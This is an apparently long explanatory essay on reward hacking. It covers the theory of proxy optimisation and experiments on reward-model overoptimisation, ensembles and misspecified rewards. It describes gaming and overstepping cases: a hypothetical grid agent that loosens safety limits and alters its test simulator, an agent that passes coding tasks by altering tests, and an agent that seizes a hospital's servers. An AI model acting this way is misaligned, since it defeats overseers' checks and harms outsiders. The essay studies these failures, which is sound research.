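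A finite list of policies has no such region, and non-trivial unhackable proxies usually exist for it. One way to find one is to start with V as the reward and gradually change it towards −V. Two policies must tie before their ranking reverses. At the first tie, the reward has lost a distinction that V makes but has not reversed any, so it is unhackable. For example, in a small world with two states, two actions and four deterministic policies, Skalse and colleagues found that rewards can produce 12 of the 24 possible strict rankings. In each of the 12, exactly one of the six pairs of policies can tie without all four tying.

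*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) fixes a gap in this result. If the visit counts of all the listed policies lie on a single line, removing one distinction between policies removes them all. This happens with a list of two policies, where any proxy that distinguishes them either agrees with V or reverses it. The correction is minor because the visit counts of longer lists rarely lie on a single line.

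### A hackable proxy may do no harm

A proxy is hackable if some change would raise it while lowering the true goal, even if an optimiser would not make that change. In Neth's example, the budget is x + y ≤ 5, the true goal is V = x + 2y and the proxy is U = y. The proxy is hackable because moving from (4, 1) to (0, 2) raises U from 1 to 2 but lowers V from 6 to 4. Yet maximising U also maximises V, since both peak at (0, 5).

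The angle between the directions in which U and V rise fastest gives a rough idea of how common the harmful changes are. If the angle is 10 degrees and all directions are equally likely, one in 18 of the small changes that raise U lowers V. But the step that raises U fastest gives 98% of the largest gain in V possible for a step of that size. Fronsdal's condition for a harmful step was an angle above 90 degrees, whereas any angle above zero makes a proxy hackable.

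Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition may be too strict. It is symmetric, so a proxy also counts as hackable if some elaborate behaviour has a low U and a very high V. Such behaviours are not a worry, because an agent is very unlikely to find them by accident. For example, an agent learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change. Simple behaviours with low U and high V are more of a concern, because an agent may find them early in training, which leads people to trust the proxy, and then abandon them as U rises further.

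The paper nevertheless concludes that learned rewards are "almost certainly hackable, and so cannot be safely optimized". The theorem supports the claim that they are hackable, but it doesn't follow that optimising them is unsafe. A proxy within B of V everywhere is almost certainly hackable too, yet maximising it gives a value of V at most 2B below the maximum. The theorem does rule out a safety guarantee based on rankings alone. Anyone who calls a proxy safe therefore has to show either that its errors are small or that the optimiser will not find the harmful changes.

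*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* contains a guarantee of this kind for a related problem, in which an agent has exactly the right reward but plans with a faulty model of how the world responds to its actions. Its U is then the right reward calculated from wrong predictions. The paper proves that two such models always rank some pair of stochastic policies in opposite orders, unless both give the same ranking of all policies or one gives every policy the same value. It then allows a tolerance ε, and counts a reversal only if the two policies differ in value by more than ε under each model.

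Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 at each step, and the model's predicted probabilities are wrong by at most 1% per step (in total variation, the largest error in the probability of any set of next states). With ε = 1, no disagreement is large enough to count if the agent plans at most about 11 steps ahead. Reducing the error to 0.01% extends this to 101 steps. A model that is accurate at each step can therefore still mislead an agent that plans far ahead.

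### What a capable agent does with an arbitrary goal

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, by Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, examines how much information about V a proxy must contain for the result of maximising it to be acceptable. In the paper's setup, a designer writes the proxy U once, before anyone knows what the agent will be able to do. The agent then learns exactly how its environment works and maximises U.

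The paper compares the result with two levels. The *contemporary value* is the best expected V of any policy that contains no information about V or the environment. For example, a humanoid robot with an untrained neural network will fall over and lie there, doing neither good nor harm. The *primordial value* is the best expected V from an agent that knows its environment and maximises a reward containing no information about V or the environment. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, by the same researchers, replaces the primordial value with the orthogonal value.

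An invented example shows how much the two levels can differ. An agent has 1,000 policies. 900 of them leave the world as it is, an outcome with V = 1. Each of the other 100 produces a different strange outcome with V = 0. The designer doesn't know which policies or outcomes are good, so a policy picked at random has an expected V of 0.9. If each of the 101 outcomes instead gets a random score, and the agent knows where every policy leads and maximises that score, it reaches the good outcome with probability 1/101, so the expected V is about 0.01.

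The random scores are assigned without regard to V, yet optimising them is disastrous. This is consistent with the earlier result that independent error cannot lower V on average, because that result requires the error to be independent of V across draws from the reference policy. Here the 900 good policies all share one outcome and therefore one score, while the bad policies have 100 separate chances of a high one. Once the scores are fixed, error and value are no longer independent across policies.

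### How many bits a safe proxy needs

In this paper, performance is catastrophic if expected V is below a threshold T, which lies between the two levels. The main theorem gives the minimum information a proxy must contain to avoid this, measured as *mutual information*, the average number of bits that U reveals about V. If the designer conveys V to the agent in a message of fixed length, the message must be at least that many bits long.

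The theorem also uses the *attainability* of an outcome, which is the highest probability with which an agent that knows the environment could bring it about. Averaging this over all the environments the designer considers possible gives the expected attainability. Let p be its value for the most attainable outcome, and let q be the primordial value plus half the standard deviation of V when an agent optimises an uninformed reward. If expected V is at least T, then

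mutual information ≥ (1/p) · D(T‖q),

where

D(T‖q) = T · log₂(T/q) + (1 − T) · log₂((1 − T)/(1 − q)).

This is the KL divergence between a coin that lands heads with probability T and one that lands heads with probability q. The theorem assumes that the values of different outcomes are independent draws from one distribution, and that the range of results an agent could bring about is unrelated to V.

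The paper separately proves a simple case, which the following numbers illustrate. There are infinitely many outcomes, each of which is safe (V = 1) with probability 0.01 and otherwise has V = 0. In any given environment, each outcome is attainable with probability one in a million. All of these chances are independent, and the agent picks the attainable outcome with the highest U.

1. Sort the outcomes at random into a million groups, then draw one group and make its members the attainable outcomes. Each outcome still has a one-in-a-million chance, so the situation is the same as before.
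2. Every group has an outcome with the highest U. The agent ends up with the top outcome of the group that comes up.
3. The designer writes U without knowing which group that will be. For the agent to reach a safe outcome half the time, half of the million top outcomes must be safe on average.
4. A top outcome that the designer picks blindly is safe with probability 0.01. Raising this probability to v takes at least D(v‖0.01) bits of information about that group.
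5. Information about one group is useless for another, because their values are independent, so the bits add up. D is convex, which makes it cheapest to spread the effort evenly.

The requirement is then D(0.5‖0.01), or about 2.33 bits, for each of a million groups, which totals 2.3 million bits, or about 290 kilobytes. The paper compares this requirement to a contingency plan. One safe outcome is easy to specify, but it will probably be unattainable, so the designer has to specify another, and then another.

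If a proxy contains less information than the threshold, the upper limit on how often the agent reaches a safe outcome falls in proportion. With 100,000 bits, for example, that limit is 6.6%.

### Is that prohibitive?

Two hundred and ninety kilobytes is roughly the size of a 50,000-word book in plain text. If the designer instead conveys V by choosing between pairs of outcomes, each choice supplies at most one bit, so the designer must make at least 2.3 million choices. That would take a lot of resources but is not impossible. The formula gives very different answers under other assumptions, such as a threshold of 0.5.

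| Attainability, p | q = 0.1 | q = 0.01 | q = one in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in a thousand | 92 bytes | 290 bytes | 1.1 kilobytes |
| One in a million | 92 kilobytes | 290 kilobytes | 1.1 megabytes |
| One in a billion | 92 megabytes | 290 megabytes | 1.1 gigabytes |
| One in a trillion | 92 gigabytes | 290 gigabytes | 1.1 terabytes |

The requirement depends much less on the rarity of safe outcomes than on attainability. It rises less than fourfold when q falls from 0.01 to one in a million, a factor of ten thousand, but ten thousandfold when outcomes become less attainable by the same factor.

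The paper argues for a far larger figure, using the example of an agent that maintains an energy grid's software. An outcome there is a complete record of future prompts, data and logs. Specifying one might take terabytes, and the contingency plan might have to list millions or billions of them. But the formula counts the bits needed to pick out *some* safe outcome, as the paper's own analysis of this factor shows. If one outcome in a hundred is safe, that takes fewer than seven bits, however long the outcome's full record is. For D to reach a terabyte at a threshold of 0.5, q would have to be about one in 2 to the power of 16 trillion.

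Safe outcomes might be that rare among all conceivable records, since nearly all strings of data are noise, but an energy grid does not produce random strings. If the records it can produce are mostly meaningful, and only meaningful records can be good, then attainability is related to V and the theorem's assumption fails.

### The assumption that outcomes are unrelated

The requirement grows so large because the theorem allows no generalisation. A designer who learns that one outcome is good can infer nothing about any other, even one that differs by a single log entry.

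Suppose instead that each outcome has 100 yes-or-no features and is good exactly when seven particular features are present. About one outcome in 128 is then good. There are 16 billion ways to choose seven features from 100, so a designer can specify the right seven in 34 bits. The resulting proxy equals V everywhere, so it is safe for any agent, even if every outcome has an attainability of one in a million. The formula does not apply here, but it would have given a requirement of 2.5 million bits.

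Human preferences are surely more complicated than seven features, and nobody knows by how much. But since V is a perfect proxy for itself, a safe proxy never needs more bits than a full description of V. The theorem treats the value of every outcome as a separate fact, so that description is as long as the list of outcomes.

The paper acknowledges this limitation and proves a second version that allows some generalisation. It divides the outcomes into cells, with V constant within each cell and independent between cells. The formula stays the same, except that p is now the attainability of the most attainable cell. This would reduce the requirement if a cell were easier to reach than a single outcome, but the paper argues that similar outcomes are likely to be attainable in the same environments. If an agent can reach either every outcome in a cell or none of them, the cell is no more attainable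 than its members, and the requirement doesn't shrink.

This reply depends on an extreme case. Suppose a cell contains a million outcomes, each with an attainability of one in a million. If either all of them are attainable or none are, the requirement is still 2.3 million bits. If they are attainable independently, an agent can reach at least one of them 63% of the time, and the requirement falls to about 3.7 bits. Broad cells such as "the grid stays on all year" seem closer to the independent case, because an agent that knows its environment can usually reach some outcome in them. Even this version leaves out rules that cover many cells at once, such as a rule against injuring people. The paper leaves other forms of generalisation to future work.

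### Rewarding what the agent does

The theorem covers only *consequentialist* objectives, which depend only on outcomes, regardless of how the agent produced them. The paper contrasts these with objectives that depend directly on the agent's actions, as when an AI system learns to imitate people.

The result depends on this restriction. If every outcome included a reliable record of the agent's policy, a designer could pick a policy blindly and reward the agent for following it. That reward would contain no information about V, yet the agent would obtain the contemporary value by maximising it. The primordial value would then be at least as high as the contemporary value, so the gap in which catastrophes occur would disappear. For similar reasons, the paper specifies that an agent with several equally good options chooses between them by their outcomes. Otherwise, a constant reward could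 leave the agent following a harmless default policy.

A capable agent might falsify the record, however. In the paper's example, the designers reward the grid's software agent for few outages and for passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety limits that trigger them, then alters the simulator so that its code still passes. To be reliable, a record of the agent's actions must be harder to alter than the simulator was.

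The paper's abstract states that the results apply to any objective that modern industrial AI development produces, but the conclusion is more cautious. Companies often stop training early and then deploy the system with its parameters frozen. Such a system is not explicitly maximising anything, and the theorem does not establish whether it behaves as if it were.

### Some optimisation is better than none

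A proxy that is too crude for a perfect optimiser may still be useful to a weaker one. The paper proves a version of this, called *Goldilocks' Law*, for finite sets of policies and outcomes. It assumes that the starting point is an even mixture of the best uninformed policies, and that there is some chance these differ in true value. Then for any number of bits, however small, there is a proxy with at most that much information, and a level of optimisation pressure, for which expected V exceeds the contemporary value.

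The proof uses the proxy U = ηV + noise, where η is small enough to keep the information below the limit. The paper applies pressure by exponential reweighting, as in training with a KL penalty. The initial slope of V with respect to pressure is η times the expected variance of V among the initial policies. This is positive, so a little pressure must increase V.

The example with 1,000 policies shows both the rise and the fall. The agent draws n policies at random and uses the one whose outcome has the highest U. In one case, each outcome's U is pure noise drawn from a normal distribution. In the other, the good outcome also gets a bonus of 0.36 standard deviations, so it scores higher than any particular bad outcome 60% of the time.

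| Policies compared | Expected V, pure noise | Expected V, weak signal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| 10 | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| All 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

Choosing between two policies by pure noise doesn't change the outcome on average, so even a weak signal produces a gain. With ten policies, the good outcome usually has to score higher than at least one bad one, and often several, and the signal is too weak for that.

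The theorem guarantees only that a suitable proxy and pressure exist. It does not identify the pressure at which V peaks, and the gain may be tiny, as it is here.

### Learning what people want along the way

Millions of bits are needed because the designer must prepare for every environment in advance. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* suggests that an agent should do better if the designer keeps updating its proxy. The designer could give feedback while watching the agent work, and the agent could ask about outcomes it is unsure of and learn people's preferences from the environment. Shah and colleagues' robot learned this way when it inferred from an intact vase that Alice disliked broken ones.

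The paper proves nothing about this approach, but its toy case suggests how much it could help. Once the environment is known, only one of the million groups matters, so a designer who can wait until then needs to supply about 2.3 bits instead of 2.3 million. But the agent must report truthfully which outcomes it can bring about, and the designer must be able to tell which are good before the agent acts. For outcomes unlike anything people have seen, the second condition may be as hard to meet as writing a safe proxy.

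## Does true performance fall below its starting level in real learned systems?

When engineers train language models or agents on a proxy, true performance often peaks and then falls. There is much less evidence that it ends below its starting level. The clearest cases come from proxies that researchers designed to go wrong, and many experiments leave the question open because researchers report the peak but little about the end point. The peak is enough for deciding when to stop training, but deciding whether to optimise the proxy at all also requires comparing the end point with the start.

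### A reward model in place of people

Plotting V against optimisation pressure takes many human judgements, which are expensive. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the human judges with a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold model. Its score is V. They used it to label pairs of responses, always marking the higher-scoring one as preferred, and trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on up to 90,000 of these comparisons. A smaller model's score is U. They then optimised a language model against U, using either best-of-n or reinforcement learning, and tracked V.

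V rose, peaked and fell under both methods. Write d for the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, and measure V from the initial policy's average. The fitted curves are

best-of-n: V = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: V = d(α − β log d).

A larger α makes V rise faster at first, and a larger β makes it start falling sooner. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, then confirmed its predictions up to n = 60,000.

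V starts at zero by definition, so it is below its starting level wherever the formula gives a negative value. Gao and colleagues do not discuss whether this happened in any run, but their formulas imply where it would. Under best-of-n, V peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at d = α/β, which is twice the distance and four times the KL divergence. Under reinforcement learning, V peaks where log d = α/β − 1 and returns to zero where log d = α/β, which is e times the distance and about 7.4 times the KL divergence.

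In practice, best-of-n takes far longer than reinforcement learning to bring V back to its starting level, because its KL divergence, log n − (n − 1)/n, grows very slowly. If V peaks at n = 100, it returns to its starting level at about 5 million samples. A run that stops at 60,000 samples gets there only if V peaked by about n = 32. In reinforcement learning without a penalty, KL divergence grows roughly as the square of the number of training steps, so 7.4 times the divergence takes only about 2.7 times as many steps. If V peaks at step 1,000, it returns to its starting level by about step 2,700.

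These figures come from extrapolating the fitted curves, which cannot hold for ever. If responses have a maximum length, there are finitely many of them, so the gold score has a minimum, although Gao and colleagues describe the eventual loss as unbounded.

Larger reward models had a smaller β, so V peaked higher and fell more slowly. More training data also helped, although reward models of every size did little better than chance with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. The size of the language model mattered less. One with 6 billion parameters started at a higher V than one with 1.2 billion and gained less, but V peaked at almost the same KL divergence in both. Adding a KL penalty had the same effect as stopping early, because V followed the same curve but settled sooner. The researchers caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

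The formula for reinforcement learning also gives an estimate of how much it helps to replace the proxy along the way. Suppose developers divide training into k rounds of equal distance and train a new reward model on fresh comparisons for each one. If α and β stay the same and the distances add up, the total gain is

k · (d/k) · (α − β log(d/k)) = d(α − β log d + β log k).

V then returns to its starting level at k times the distance, or k² times the KL divergence. Ten rounds would therefore multiply the KL divergence at that point by a hundred. Gao and colleagues derive the formula under these assumptions and leave testing them to future work.

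They attribute the downturn mainly to the extremal variant of Goodhart's law. As optimisation proceeds, the language model produces text unlike the responses the small reward model was trained on, and U becomes a worse guide to V. This fits the explanation in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that the errors depend on V.

### The gold model is a proxy too

Gao and colleagues list the answers that best-of-n chose for one riddle, "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The proxy was a reward model with 12 million parameters.

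| Answers sampled | Answer chosen | U | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A ramble about mussels and clams | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 3 | A pipe that has trouble staying full | 0.03 | −0.02 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 30 | Something for stirring liquid | 0.65 | −0.15 |
| 100 to 1,000 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 to 10,000 | A bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

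The gold score never falls below its starting level here, although it drops a long way after the sponge. Scores on single questions are noisier than the averages the formulas describe.

The last row shows a weakness in the whole design. The gold model scores the pothole above the sponge, but few people would prefer it. Judged by people, the best answer came at ten samples, yet the later pothole answer got a new high gold score. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their set-up leaves out any mismatch between the gold labels and what people want. So a gold score that stays above its starting level does not guarantee that people would judge the end point better than the start.

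### Can better reward models prevent the fall?

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, reproduced the rise and fall with open models and tried to prevent it by using several reward models at once. They trained five reward models on the same comparisons and from the same pretrained model, varying only the random seed. A 7-billion-parameter reward model fitted to human preferences supplied V. Because human annotators often disagree, they also ran a version with a quarter of the training labels wrong.

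They combined the five scores in three ways: the average, the lowest score, and the average minus a penalty proportional to the variance among the five. The penalty lowered the combined score of responses that the models scored differently.

Under best-of-n with up to 12,500 samples, V did not fall from its peak when the proxy was the lowest score or the penalised average, even with wrong labels. Using the plain average with wrong labels did lead to overoptimisation, because one model that greatly overrates a response still pulls up the average, and best-of-n is good at finding such responses. Under reinforcement learning, the two cautious scores reduced the fall in V but did not eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 prevented the fall while reducing V very little. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which lowered performance considerably.

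Taking the lowest score works as long as at least one of the five models does not overrate the response. Models trained on the same data from the same pretrained starting point are likely to share some mistakes, and an ensemble does not protect against those. Eisenstein and colleagues were more cautious in the title of a 2023 paper, writing that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

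*Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) shared even more of the network by using one reward model with three output layers, each producing its own score. V was similar to that with three separate reward models, and both methods avoided the fall that occurred with a single score. The shared model takes far fewer resources to train.

V can fall even without a separate reward model. Some methods train a language model directly on pairs of better and worse responses, so the proxy is implicit in the training objective. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) measured V for these methods by how often GPT-4 preferred the model's response to a human-written one. The formula for reinforcement learning fitted the results well, with half the error of a quadratic curve. These methods tend to favour long answers, but correcting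 for length did not stop V from falling and may have made the fall worse.

More human comparisons raise the peak, but slowly. In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated the gold-model experiment on a larger scale, with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, then used best-of-n with up to 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts. The highest V each proxy reached grew roughly as the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. This curve explained 99% of the variation for the smallest proxy, although a plain logarithm fitted almost as well. If the gain were exactly proportional to that square root, going from 300,000 comparisons to 300 million would raise the peak by only about a quarter.

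Aouad and colleagues also prove that no policy can do better than roughly this in a simplified model where the values of different responses are independent and normally distributed. The limit is

gain in V ≤ σ · √(2 · min(K, log(1 + 2pM))),

where σ is the standard deviation of V, K is the KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons and p is the chance that a response is relevant to a given prompt. Beyond a KL divergence of about log(pM), extra optimisation has nothing left to gain from the data. They recommend increasing the permitted divergence at about that rate.

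The theorem explains why the gains run out, but not why V would fall. Its proxy U is the best possible estimate of V given the comparisons, so the average V of the chosen responses equals their average U, and optimising U harder cannot lower V on average. A fall therefore requires a reward model that systematically overestimates V for the responses the optimiser finds. The experiments focus on the height of the peak, so they do not establish whether V later returned to its starting level.

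### Sudden drops in more capable agents

If V declines smoothly, an engineer has some chance to stop in time, but Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, found that the drop can be abrupt. They tested nine proxies in four simulated settings: road traffic, a COVID-19 outbreak, blood glucose control and the video game Riverraid. They made the agents more capable, mainly by giving them larger neural networks. For five of the nine proxies, more capable agents achieved a higher U but a lower V. In four of those five cases, V dropped suddenly at a certain level of capability.

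In one traffic simulation, the agent controls a car joining a motorway. V depends on the average journey time, and U is the average speed. Smaller networks learned to join the motorway, which slowed the other traffic slightly. Larger networks stopped the car on the slip road and left it there. Average speed rose because the many cars already on the motorway no longer had to make room. Average journey time became much longer because the people in the car were stuck. Nothing in the smaller networks' behaviour suggested that larger ones would stop the car.

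Other cases were less clear-cut. In the outbreak simulation, U counted public health and the economy but left out the political downside of restrictions. Larger networks imposed restrictions earlier, which kept hospital use low and allowed milder restrictions on average, but a government might struggle to justify acting before people could see the danger. In the glucose simulation, U was the patient's medical risk and V was the patient's expected bill. Larger networks lowered the risk by giving more insulin. At $0.32 a unit for insulin and $1,350 for an emergency visit, avoiding one visit pays for about 4,200 units, but the extra insulin still cost more than it saved. A patient who can easily afford the insulin would consider this an improvement.

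Four proxies did no harm as the networks grew. In one version of Riverraid, the proxy U rewarded the agent for surviving while shooting as little as possible, and the true goal V was the ordinary game score. Agents that flew better survived longer and collected more points, so U and V rose together.

Even where V dropped, U and V were usually positively correlated both early in training and at the end, as in the skill and consumption model.

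Pan and colleagues mostly compare larger networks with smaller ones. Their results show that greater capability can reduce V, but not that the large networks did worse than an untrained agent or no agent at all. For the motorway, a comparison with no agent would require the average journey time when people drive every car.

They also tried to detect the bad policies without measuring V. Each detector compared a policy's actions with those of a smaller network that people had checked and found acceptable, and treated a large difference as a warning. Results varied widely between settings. One detector gave a bad policy a higher warning score than an acceptable one 89% of the time in a traffic simulation, but only 45% of the time in the outbreak simulation, which is worse than guessing.

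### A legal model that stopped answering

*Better Call Reward* (Sahoo and Shenk, 2026) measured V in a language model before and after training and reported a large fall. The experiment trained Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on yes-or-no legal questions. The proxy gave credit for citations, legal jargon and length. The model was prompted to end with a line giving its answer, but the proxy gave no credit for an answer, right or wrong. Training took about four hours on one GPU and included a small KL penalty.

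U rose steadily. On 320 test questions the model had not seen in training, accuracy fell from 50% to 7%, or from about 160 correct answers to about 22.

| Response | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 160 | 23 |
| Wrong answer | 128 | 12 |
| No answer in the required form | 32 | 285 |

If V is accuracy, this is pessimisation relative to the model before training, and by a wide margin. A coin toss would have been right about half the time. Accuracy also showed no sign of an early rise. On a separate set of 84 questions, it was 50% after 15 of the 476 training steps, 44% after 30 and 33% after 45. The recorded KL divergence was still below 0.01 at step 45.

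The size of the fall depends on how bad it is to give no answer. Accuracy counts a missing answer the same as a wrong one. Sahoo and Shenk also tracked a second measure, which gives +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for none. By that measure, the average in the table falls only from 0.10 to 0.03, and it stayed close to zero during training. If a wrong answer does more than about 1.2 times as much harm as a right one does good, the model does better after training than before, because it gives so few wrong answers. That weighting is plausible for legal advice. The same training run therefore causes a large loss, a small loss or a gain depending on how V is defined, and the data cannot settle which definition is right.

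The mechanism closely resembles Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's budget model. A response could contain at most 256 tokens, but the proxy kept rewarding length up to about 308 words, which exceeds that limit. The average response grew from 136 tokens early in training to about 250 in the second half. The required answer came last, so a response that hit the limit too early had no answer. The proxy rewarded citations, jargon and length but not the answer line, which had to fit within the same fixed budget.

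The model may also have learned to avoid committing to an answer. Sahoo and Shenk suggest retesting it with a higher token limit. If the answers reappeared, the limit would explain much of the loss. It is also unclear whether the model's legal ability changed. Of the questions it answered, it got 56% right before training and 66% afterwards, but the second figure is based on 35 answers. On the smaller set of 84 questions, only one of the five answers it gave after training was right.

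The researchers designed a score to detect text that looks more lawyerly than it is, but it measured little except length, which the proxy already rewarded. Once nearly every response had reached the token limit, the score was close to its maximum for all of them and could no longer separate good responses from bad. A warning signal that shares its inputs with the proxy is likely to fail in this way. The researchers' citation check did no better, because it tested only whether a case name had a plausible form. All 12 names it found in the trained model's responses to the smaller set passed.

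This is a single training run with an extreme proxy. Developers who train a reward model on human preferences at least give it examples in which right answers usually beat wrong ones. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a survey of such failures, observes that they rarely look like total collapse in large models. More often, the model learns to look good to whoever is evaluating it. The legal model's failure is unusual because anyone can see that the answer is missing. The small model that Kwa and his co-authors rewarded for the word "the" also collapsed visibly under an artificial proxy. The two experiments show that ordinary training methods can push a language model below its starting level, but not how often this happens with the reward models that companies use.

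### Scores that overstate ability

Wang and colleagues sort these failures by what the system exploits. In the simplest failures, the system exploits surface features of a response, such as its length. In the most serious, it interferes with the tests, tools or records people use to evaluate it. An agent that can run programs has far more ways to do this than a chatbot.

Suppose an agent passes 90 out of 100 programming tasks, but reviewers find that it passed 60 of those by altering the tests. Its score is 90 if cheating counts as success and 30 if it counts as failure.

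If U is the first figure and V is the second, two thirds of the agent's score is error. This doesn't imply that V has fallen, because ability could have risen throughout training while the score rose faster. Checking whether V fell would require counting honest passes at several points in training. The second figure may also understate ability, since an agent can cheat on a task it could have completed honestly.

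### Harm to a third party

An agent could also harm people who have nothing to do with the score. For example, an agent that a company is testing on programming tasks could take over a hospital's servers to run its programs faster.

The outcome for the hospital was clearly below baseline value, because it would have been better off if nobody had run the agent. The hospital's servers matter to people but aren't part of the agent's score, so this would be harm to an unmentioned feature.

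A single incident of this kind would not test the theorems, however, because the result for independent error allows a disaster as long as optimisation has not made it more likely than it was under the reference policy. Checking this would require the frequency of such incidents before and after the relevant training, across all evaluations, including those in which nothing went wrong. Reported incidents are a poor guide to that frequency because they leave out the uneventful evaluations. A large number of agents would not necessarily help, since hundreds of agents that exchanged messages and acted together would be closer to one trial than to hundreds.

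The budget theorem would be no easier to test with one incident. It describes the state an optimiser reaches after raising U as far as it can, but an agent might do the damage long before reaching that state, or without gaining any score. A proper test would run the same evaluation many times, with agents at several stages of training, and record both the score and any damage to outsiders. It would have to run in a sealed copy of the outside world so that the damage didn't affect real outsiders.

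## How far can a proxy be pushed with a guarantee?

Measuring V throughout training takes a lot of resources, so it would help to know in advance how far one can optimise a proxy before V could fall below its starting level. Several theorems answer this by limiting how far the optimised policy may move from some starting point. They all depend on a number that somebody has to supply.

### Correlation under the reference policy

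*Correlated Proxies* requires a proxy U to have a positive correlation r with V across the situations and actions that the reference policy produces. It defines reward hacking as occurring when a policy optimised for U obtains less V than the reference policy. The correlation requirement excludes cases such as U = −V, where optimising U lowers V but nobody would call U a proxy. It also allows U and V to differ by any amount in situations the reference policy never reaches. For example, average speed is a reasonable proxy for short journeys as long as people drive normally, even though it rises when a car blocks the slip road.

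Measure U and V in standard deviations under the reference policy, and write ΔU and ΔV for the changes in their averages. The distance moved is the *chi-squared divergence*, χ². To calculate it, divide each outcome's new probability by its old one, subtract 1, square the result, and average over the reference policy. The paper proves that

ΔV ≥ (1/r) · (ΔU − √((1 − r²) · χ²)).

A tighter bound, which the paper does not give, takes four steps.

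1. Split V into the part that U predicts and a remainder: V = rU + √(1 − r²) · Z, where Z has variance 1 and is uncorrelated with U.
2. Let w be an outcome's new probability divided by its old one. The change in any quantity's average is its covariance with w, and the variance of w is χ².
3. Since U and Z are uncorrelated, they cannot together account for more than all of the variance of w. So ΔU² + ΔZ² ≤ χ².
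4. At worst, then, ΔZ is −√(χ² − ΔU²), which gives

ΔV ≥ rΔU − √((1 − r²)(χ² − ΔU²)).

When r = 0.6 and χ² = 4, V may have fallen by as much as 0.79 if U has risen by 1 (1.0 by the paper's formula), but must have risen by at least 0.38 if U has risen by 1.8 (0.33 by the paper's formula). Both formulas rule out a fall in V under the same condition, ΔU² ≥ (1 − r²)χ², which here means that U has risen by at least 1.6.

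A large gain in U is therefore reassuring when the policy has not moved far. If the policy has moved a long way for a small gain, most of the movement did something other than raise U, and it could have lowered V.

The condition is hard to meet under strong selection, because keeping the top fraction q of outcomes gives χ² = 1/q − 1, which grows as q shrinks. If U is normally distributed, the bound is as follows.

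| Outcomes kept, by U | χ² | Gain in U | Lowest change in V allowed at r = 0.6 | Correlation needed to rule out harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top half | 1 | 0.80 | −0.004 | 0.603 |
| Top 10% | 9 | 1.75 | −0.89 | 0.81 |
| Top 1% | 99 | 2.67 | −6.1 | 0.963 |
| Top 0.1% | 999 | 3.37 | −23 | 0.994 |

If U and V were jointly normal, selecting the top 10% would raise V by 1.05. The bound allows a loss of 0.89 because it covers every relationship between U and V with the same correlation. It is much looser than the skill and consumption model requires. That model also had a correlation of 0.6, and even with heavy-tailed consumption, V fell below its starting level only when selection reached about the top 0.3%.

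Smooth reweighting does better at low optimisation pressure. If U is normally distributed, the correlation is 0.6 and the reweighting is exponential, the bound rules out harm until the mean of U has risen by about 0.91 standard deviations, which corresponds to a KL divergence of 0.42 nats.

### Where r comes from

Somebody has to measure V on a sample of the reference policy's behaviour to estimate r. *Correlated Proxies* shows that ordinary training of a reward model can also provide a figure. If the model's mean squared error on that behaviour is at most ε times the variance of V, then r is at least 1 − ε. (The same argument, done with slightly more care, gives √(1 − ε), so an ε of 0.19 gives 0.9 instead of 0.81.)

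Small errors in r matter a lot at high pressure. In the earlier example, where U equals V except in the one outcome in 10,000 that is a facsimile, the true correlation is 0.995. A sample of 1,000 outcomes has a 90% chance of containing no facsimiles, in which case the estimate of r is exactly 1. The bound would then imply that V rises as much as U at any pressure, but keeping only outcomes with U of at least 4 lowers mean V to −2.8. With the correct r, the bound would not have ruled out harm, because that requires a gain of nearly 9 standard deviations and this selection achieves only 4.8.

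Lukas Fluri, in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, summarises a 2025 paper about the same gap between a reward model's average accuracy and its accuracy in the situations that optimisation leads to. The paper calls a training distribution *safe* if every reward model with a low enough average error on it leads to a policy with low regret. If the distribution gives every possible transition some probability, a small enough error guarantees low regret. But the less likely the rarest transition is, the smaller the error must be, and in a realistic environment the required error is too small to achieve.

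If people instead fix the permitted error in advance, many distributions are unsafe. Suppose true rewards run from 0 to 1, and one harmful style of answer makes up one training example in 10,000. A reward model that gives this style 1.1 instead of 0, and is right about everything else, has an average error of 0.00011. An agent that maximises the reward model's score uses the harmful style every time. Fluri gives the example of a chatbot that refuses dangerous requests except when it can answer with a cat emoji in place of every space.

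More data on that style would correct the reward for that style. But suppose there are 1,000 harmful styles that don't overlap. However people collect their data, at least one style makes up no more than a thousandth of it, so a learned reward can have an average error of about 0.001 and still be disastrous. The paper proves a general version of this, in which no training distribution is safe.

Similar results apply to training with a penalty for moving away from a reference policy. A penalty of fixed weight can fail because a reward model may overrate a rare response by enough to outweigh the penalty. The chi-squared theorem addresses this by making the weight proportional to the standard deviation of U, so an extreme reward increases the penalty. But an engineer who estimates that standard deviation from a sample without the rare response will still set the weight too low.

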